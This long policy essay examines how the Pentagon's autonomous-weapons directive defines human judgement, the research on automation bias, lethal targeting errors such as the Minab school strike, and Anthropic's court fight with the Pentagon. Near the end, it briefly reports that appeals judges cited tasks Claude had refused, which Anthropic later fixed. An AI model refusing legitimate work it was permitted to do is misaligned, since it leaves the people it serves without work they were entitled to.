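Interpretations are harder to track because the Pentagon rarely publishes them. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that appropriate judgement means "an informed human decision before the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Both readings add requirements that the clause doesn't state. If a decision has to be informed, for example, a commander probably can't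 launch based on a report from the day before. But Horowitz had left the Pentagon when he wrote this, and the research service advises Congress, so an official reviewing a weapon could ignore both readings.

### A tank formation that scatters

In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm counts as semi-autonomous at launch and needs no senior approval, because an operator has selected a particular formation of tanks. Whether the drones may hunt the tanks one at a time after the formation scatters depends on how "specific target group" is read.

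The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, so on a strict reading the drones have to break off or ask her for new instructions.

On a looser reading, she selected, say, twelve tanks that happened to be together, and each is still her choice wherever it goes. This is reasonable if sensors have tracked every tank since she picked it. Without that tracking, a drone that finds a tank behind a barn can detect only that it is the right model in roughly the right place. The tank might belong to another unit that has since driven in. Attacking it on that evidence means attacking a type of target, and the Department of Defense does not accept a type as a specific target group.

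A lawyer who wanted to let the drones continue could still argue from the directive's treatment of fire-and-forget missiles. Their crews need only "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect just the selected targets, and the directive sets no minimum for that probability. A brigade that launched as quickly as it could and drew the smallest search area it could might say that it had maximised the probability, even if it remained low.

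The rule that an attack must stay within the limits the commander and operator intended supports the opposite conclusion. If the commander meant to hit tanks in an open field, drones searching a village are outside her intentions, but perhaps not if she simply meant to destroy those tanks. The answer could depend on how she phrased the order.

None of these readings accounts for changes in the tank's surroundings. The operator weighed the risk to civilians when the tank was in a field, but even if a drone finds the right tank, the tank may now be next to a farmhouse. Just Security says that hunting the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible if the swarm's actions then violated the law.

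If Pentagon lawyers adopted the looser reading without requiring continuous tracking, swarms that find tanks to target on their own could be fielded without senior review or any change to the directive's text. There is no public evidence that they have adopted or rejected this reading.

### Weapons that do less than they could

A weapon can also become autonomous without any change in how the rules are interpreted. Anduril's Altius drones, running on the company's Lattice software, can already recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt as a coordinated swarm under one operator. If a new setting or standing order removed the operator's final decision on each target, the same drones would be autonomous weapons.

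The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment, is a weaker example. Early versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing the data link, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. A crew that handed control to the software sooner would see less of the target before impact, but the munition would stay semi-autonomous because the operator would still have chosen the target.

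The directive covers changes like the one to the Altius. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from senior review. Making a non-autonomous weapon autonomous also triggers both reviews, unless the new version is exempt. So a US officer who switched off the approval step for an attack on enemy tanks on their own authority would be breaking the rules. But the commanders who must prevent this may be the ones who most want the extra autonomy, and the drone would look the same to anyone outside the unit.

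These examples are also evidence against a simple decline, because the users still required a person's approval when the technology would have let them drop it. They may have done so more out of caution about the technology than on principle. Just Security notes that such restraint often comes from technical limitations, in which case it could fade as the software improves.

### What is public about senior reviews

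The record of senior reviews should show how officials apply the standard, but almost none of it is public. The last clear figure for the number of reviews is zero, which a Pentagon spokesperson gave Breaking Defense in 2019. One possible reason, illustrated by the Altius, is that a company or programme office can avoid the review by keeping an operator's approval in the design.

After the 2023 revision, officials disclosed even less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through review. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, said there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but that he couldn't comment on any of them. A spokesperson twice declined to answer. In August 2023 an unnamed senior official said, "We have started that process", and added that the details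 were "not unclassified".

That remark is the best public sign that reviews have begun, but it is ambiguous. "That process" might mean that three senior officials were examining a weapon, or only that the new working group had started to meet. No approval, refusal or waiver is publicly known.

The Congressional Research Service used to tell Congress that the United States was "not known" to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. In the March 2026 edition of its report, it wrote instead that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had already developed them. The new wording is more guarded, but it doesn't show that the military has fielded such a weapon. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hadn't.

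Congress should know more. Three successive defence policy acts require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about:

- any change to the directive, within 30 days and with reasons;
- the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, in an annual report until the end of 2029;
- any waiver of senior review.

According to DefenseScoop (2024), the bill establishing the annual report required it to cover waivers and their dates, weapons still under review, and weapons officials had refused to approve. The statutory text on waivers, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to explain why it granted a waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It also amends the annual reporting requirement to mention "any legal review" alongside review by senior officials.

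The annual reports and waiver notices must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Unclassified documents are not necessarily published, however, and the Congressional Research Service described the reporting duties in March 2026 without giving any figures from a report. The annual report covers autonomous weapons, so it would probably leave out a swarm that lawyers had classed as semi-autonomous. A broad reading of "specific target group" could therefore reduce what Congress is told as well as what senior officials review.

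### Signs of weaker checking

The evidence is better for the offices and procedures that support the standard. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The GAO surveyed one official from each project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

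Four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are guidance rather than rules, and some projects were at an early stage.

The survey covers ten projects, too few to describe the whole department, and gives no earlier figure for comparison. It therefore shows gaps in practice, but not that practice has become worse. The answers on monitoring would matter a great deal for an autonomous weapon awaiting its second senior review, when officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place, but less for a planning tool years from use.

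Staffing is a clearer problem. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, that office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them. The directive can keep its requirement for rigorous testing while fewer people are available to check compliance.

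The Pentagon has also sped up decisions on weapons that shoot down drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release from autumn 2026 reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memo that tells approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a task force.

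The memo does not change policy on how forces may use these weapons. Many of its measures are sensible, such as reusing test results for the same system in the same role, and drones can threaten a base at short notice. But a supervised gun that defends a staffed base against drones is already exempt from senior review, so legal and safety reviews are among the main remaining checks. Pressure to finish them quickly could weaken the standard in practice, even though the directive stays the same.

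### The overdue update

Memorandum 11 gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. No update had been made public by early December, so its wording cannot be compared with the 2023 version. He may have missed the deadline or signed an update without releasing it.

The silence is unusual, since the Federation of American Scientists described the 2012 directive the week after Carter signed it, and the Department of Defense announced the 2023 version itself. If Hegseth signed an update by the deadline, the law required him to notify the defence committees by early October, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

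The update could tighten the policy as well as loosen it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some decision-support systems under the directive for the first time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text requires testers to confirm that AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it quickly, but it sets no minimum standard for passing, which an update could add.

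In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would make the standard firmer. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, and spell out more of what the standard requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

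Read literally, those requirements would be hard for a swarm to meet if jamming cut it off from its operator at launch. The present directive would not create the same difficulty. Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Arms Control Association reads the bill as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

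### Was there a rule to erode?

Horowitz argues that critics who say the policy has eroded are measuring it against a rule that never existed, since the directive has never required a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point before the 2023 revision, and the Congressional Research Service still makes it. They are right about the text, since a weapon that attacks under human monitoring could have complied with the directive in 2012.

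But Pentagon officials helped create the misunderstanding. Horowitz concedes that senior leaders sometimes describe a human-in-the-loop requirement that isn't in the policy, and he recalls an Air Force official who even promised "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has consistently opposed. Citizens who believed such statements were relying on assurances, which officials can withdraw more easily than they can rewrite a directive.

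The reply also doesn't cover practice. If people go from initiating actions to monitoring them, as predicted in the April 2026 doctrine, they will do less in each strike than they do now. The directive would allow this change, but it would still loosen what the armed forces do in practice.

It also does not cover the 2023 revision, which widened some exemptions and tightened other rules. The Arms Control Association thought the new version seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Horowitz's view was that the policy had not undergone any major change. Both can be true, because a clearer procedure can lead to more weapons even if its requirements are no easier to meet.

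On the public evidence, the central clause has not loosened, though the exemptions have somewhat. The checks that support the clause look weaker than they did in 2023. No reviewer's decision is public, so it is unknown whether reviewers now accept less human judgement than before.

The text of the update would partly settle whether the standard has loosened, especially if it changed the definition of a specific target group, the exemptions or the grounds for a waiver. The annual reports to Congress would show how many weapons officials had approved, refused or excused from review. The working group's advice on borderline weapons would be the most useful evidence, since it would show whether the Pentagon allows a swarm sent to attack one formation to search for that formation's tanks.

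## Does a person's approval amount to judgement?

The directive doesn't specify how much a person must do before a strike, and US officials often answer worries about this by promising that a person will approve it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post from March 2026, during the war with Iran, by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", then praised AI tools for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. If that work includes a person's checks, his promise is much less reassuring.

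### What an approver needs

Suppose software labels a house as an enemy headquarters and proposes a strike, which an officer must approve or reject. She is judging the proposal if she would probably have refused a bad one, and merely ratifying it if she would have approved almost anything on her screen.

To judge a proposed target, a person needs time to examine the evidence and notice what is missing. She also needs independent information. If the software labels a house a headquarters because of an old database entry, opening the same database doesn't test that claim. A recent photograph, or a call to someone who has seen the house, would.

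She has to understand the system too. A score of 95 per cent might mean that 95 per cent of such houses turned out to be headquarters, or only that this one resembles the pictures the software was trained on. She must also be free to refuse, and her right to say no protects nobody if her superiors treat every refusal as a delay or pass the target to another officer until someone approves it.

To exercise judgement, an officer needs sources that don't all share the same mistake and more than ten seconds to use them. Software may also have narrowed her options before she sees any of them. Researchers usually describe automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and picking the wrong one because the software favours it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns instead that the better options may never reach the commander. It attributes this less to the software than to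 military institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty.

### Seconds per target

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Software nominates 80 targets an hour, or 960 in a 12-hour shift, and ten officers review them. Together the officers have 120 hours, or 432,000 seconds. The table starts with the most generous assumption, and each later row adds one complication.

| Conditions, each added to those above | Seconds per target |
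|---|---|
| One officer reviews each target and nobody takes a break | 450 |
| Breaks, handovers and paperwork take a quarter of the shift | 338 |
| Two officers must check each target | 169 |
| The software nominates five times as many targets | 34 |

An officer with seven and a half minutes could open a recent satellite image and compare it with the file, but with 34 seconds she could only read a summary and glance at a picture. The fivefold rise is plausible, since Steckler's figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, include a rise of the same size after the military added a language model.

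The team could recover some time by opening only the 800 nominations the software ranked highest, which would give each pair of officers about 200 seconds per target. People in the other 4,000 places would be safer. But the officers couldn't choose a less dangerous target further down the list, and they wouldn't know whether there was one.

Alternatively, the commander could add staff. For two officers to spend ten minutes on each of the 4,800 nominations, the shift would need 178 officers instead of ten. Software could ease this shortage by gathering the evidence for a check, but it makes the shortage worse if it speeds up only the nominations.

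### What three inquiries found

The Patriot air-defence system classifies objects and can fire with or without an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating a missile diving towards their radar, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both airmen died. According to the British board of inquiry, the software had classified the aircraft by its flight path, using criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's friendly-identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information about other aircraft in the area.

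A person approved the shot, but the crew had about a minute to decide, had been trained to trust the system, and had almost nothing to check the software against. Ten days later a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that established practice was to default to the automated settings.

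A reliable link to other radars might have saved the Tornado, but letting the Patriot fire by itself would not have. Such a link would also have been automation, of the information operators received rather than the decision to fire. The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended more operator involvement.

People had much more time to decide before a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was expecting an attack because intercepted calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering. A Predator crew in Nevada found three vehicles nearby and followed them for more than three hours. The crew saw groups of men, objects that looked like rifles, and travellers who stopped to pray, and took the convoy for a Taliban force. Video analysts in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew doubted it, and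 the reports that reached the ground commander described the children as adolescents. He approved the strike, and helicopters killed as many as 23 civilians.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew and also faulted the command posts that should have questioned it. No software had chosen the convoy. More automation might have helped if it had sent the analysts' reports straight to the commander or marked possible children on every screen. But software for detecting armed men in convoys could easily have reinforced what the crew already believed.

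The third inquiry concerned the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and many Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence had led the military to expect another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours, saw its driver make stops, collect a bag and load containers, and concluded that he was carrying explosives. He worked for a US aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

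Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended procedures to challenge a team's assumptions before it fires. A program that tracked the Corolla more accurately would still have followed the wrong car. Checking the driver's stops against the addresses of aid organisations might have given the team reason to doubt the target, if someone had supplied the program with those addresses.

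In August 2009, Ray Ramos made a similar mistake on a mountainside in Khowst, Afghanistan. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

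Ramos had several sources, and they all agreed. But soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see a distant figure as an enemy, so the confirmations may have been less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers infer which it is from context that software doesn't understand. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify.

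His own case is better evidence for his narrower proposal, a machine that interrupts an overconfident person, than for the claim that people judge such scenes well, which it doesn't prove. He also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. That matters for accountability, but it didn't make the decision any better.

### Experiments on automation bias

These cases can't show how often people defer to software, because they come from inquiries into disasters. Horowitz and Kahn tested this deference in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and most participants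 could change their answer after seeing it. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that extensive knowledge makes them more careful.

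The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because switching to correct advice is not a bias. Many participants had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The researchers measured bias more directly, by counting how often people changed their answer to match an AI's wrong advice in rounds where they could have checked the answer by eye. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. In trials with wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

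Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. That is a good sign, and the researchers think military training may explain it. They can't be sure, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. In both groups, people failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers call this algorithm aversion but acknowledge that some participants may have trusted their first answer.

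*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much gloomier result. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. They saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second, and then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. It told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

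When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their first answers were 72 per cent accurate on average, but their accuracy in those trials fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. People who reversed had been less confident to begin with and were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it.

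Much of the gap may arise because Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, while the cadets could look at the aircraft again. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched more often in the harder rounds. People apparently rely on a machine most when they can't check it, which is a reason to worry about the 34-second review.

In the experiments closest to real targeting, participants tended to be less willing to rely on AI than on people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting aid. The paper reports strong evidence of this algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked many civilian casualties. The researchers' article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), which appears to describe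 the same research, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, and they caution that this was a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers won't automatically approve whatever the software proposes, but it doesn't show that they approve the right strikes. An explanation that makes an officer more willing to trust a recommendation improves her judgement only if it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

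This evidence doesn't show what happens late in a long shift. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and they were not under pressure from a general to produce a thousand targets. Long experience with a good system may also make people less careful, since an officer who has seen 400 sound nominations has less reason to examine the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies.

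Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

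### Targeting software in recent wars

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs and presents them to commanders and their staff. Before the Iran war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. The comparison covers speed and output, but not how many mistakes each team made or how many the larger team caught because more people had seen each file.

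During the Iran war, Central Command used Maven to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that software cut much of this work from hours to several minutes. Commanders could choose whether to use the saved time to check the targets. The directive gave them no instructions on this because it covers weapons, not the software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly assume it preserves the human role.

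The best-known accusation that human approval was a formality concerns Israel's use of similar software in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that the system identified militants and described it as a database that helped analysts cross-reference intelligence.

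Kahn and colleagues consider the report that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to its rules of engagement, especially the level of confidence that commanders would accept. One of them, Horowitz, used to run the Pentagon office responsible for its autonomy policy, so he may be inclined to blame commanders rather than software. But even on this account, if a commander accepts targets at 90 per cent confidence and the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 will be wrong. The human decision is then mainly the choice of threshold, and the officer who reviews each name can do little about these errors without information of her own.

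### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the compound.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the department had still not published the report by early December. In October, Hegseth's aides planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public therefore knows the findings mainly from what unnamed officials who took part in the investigation told reporters.

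They describe small failures that added up. US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven with its old classification, alongside the other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day.

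The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after the Kabul strike, but Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and one might not have caught the error.

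Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the officials' account doesn't contradict it.

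The reported problem with AI is therefore that some people trusted software to do a check it may never have been designed to do. No public evidence shows that AI selected the school, classified it as military or made an error in analysing it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise concludes that the reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack. Even the claim that people relied too much on the software comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished report, and over-reliance could turn out to matter less than the database or the cuts.

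If the claim is right, the personnel made an error of omission: they failed to act because no alert appeared. The West Point experiment could test only whether people followed wrong advice, so its encouraging result doesn't cover this kind of mistake. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which is close to what Ramos wanted on his ridge. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. But if officers take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound, they may check even less.

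UN investigators judged the attack by what people should have done. According to the Los Angeles Times, their fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm the site's military use, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks. The findings are not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on them, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians.

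### Human error and nominal approval

Advocates of targeting software can fairly point out that people made the fatal mistakes in Uruzgan and Kabul without such software, despite having hours of video, several teams and every chance to stop. A rule that keeps AI out of targeting would leave the weaknesses behind those mistakes in place, and a program that detected the painted football pitch at Minab might have saved the school. According to NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates one such use of AI, comparing data from several platforms to corroborate it.

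Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a related hope that software will handle technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as compliance with the law of war. At Minab, the legal question depended on the details. A lawyer who concluded that a Revolutionary Guard facility was a lawful target would have been right about such a facility, but the building was a school.

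Critics are also right that an approval can conceal how little a person decided. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in the process before a strike. If they all start from the same database entry, their approvals rest on a single source. An officer with 34 seconds and a screen that shows only the software's reasons for attacking is formally in the loop and would be responsible for the strike, but the software or the database would already have determined the outcome. This could happen even with software that is usually right, so a good average record doesn't show that anyone is exercising judgement.

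The number of refusals doesn't show whether officers are exercising judgement. A team that rejects one target nomination in a hundred might have excellent software or inattentive officers. Commanders could find out which during exercises by adding a few known mistakes to the target list, such as a clinic still labelled as a military site, and counting how many the officers catch at wartime pace.

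## Who can hold the Pentagon to a limit?

A commander can already test her officers with false targets, but making a reluctant Pentagon run that test is much harder because the Pentagon writes its own rules on human judgement. A deputy secretary signed each version of the directive, and a successor could rewrite the central clause or waive senior review without a vote in Congress. Outsiders generally can't sue to enforce an internal directive.

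If Hegseth deleted "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, the law of war would still require a commander who sent fifty drones into the valley to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected harm and take feasible precautions. But nobody would have to show, before she received the drones, that their design allowed her to do this. The law of war is also hard to enforce against a state that investigates itself. UN investigators' findings on the Minab school are not binding, and the Pentagon has not published any findings of its own.

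Outside the Pentagon, suppliers can refuse to sell, Congress can legislate or withhold money, and auditors can publish their findings. In 2026, all three tried to influence the Pentagon's use of AI.

### Anthropic's two conditions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Neither side disputes most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

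In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its terms but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, spent the winter exchanging arguments and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary. Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet do it reliably, that a mistake could be grave, and that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

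Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". An objection of principle like this might never lapse, even once the model is good enough to resolve objections about reliability. The Pentagon therefore had grounds to wonder which kind of objection it was dealing with.

Hegseth had already ordered an "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts on 9 January. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon could not do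 without a company that the first would label dangerous. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

In practice, the two sides disagreed about cases like the swarm in the valley. The directive allowed senior officials to approve drones that hunt armoured vehicles without anyone approving each strike. Anthropic's terms were stricter and would have kept Claude from running those drones. But they would still have let staff use Claude to help prepare target lists for officers to approve, as the military did in the war with Iran. The company's limit therefore left much the same gap on targeting software as the directive did.

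The law of war doesn't specify how much human judgement a strike needs. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" in its contract therefore leaves that question largely to Pentagon policy, which the department can change while the contract is running.

### Two designations and two courts

Trump and Hegseth began carrying out the threat on the afternoon of the deadline. The measures went well beyond cancelling a contract, and the courts have treated them differently.

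| Measure | Date in 2026 | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | 27 February | A California judge ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | 27 February | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a military procurement law | Early March | The same judge struck it down |
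| Designation under section 4713, a 2018 law on supply chain security | Early March | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department was therefore prepared to keep using the software for up to six months during a war, despite having just called it a security risk.

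Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three measures she was reviewing. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining complaint was about trust, based on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here". She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

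The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

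Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority read the 2018 law as depending on what a supplier does rather than why. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

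Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

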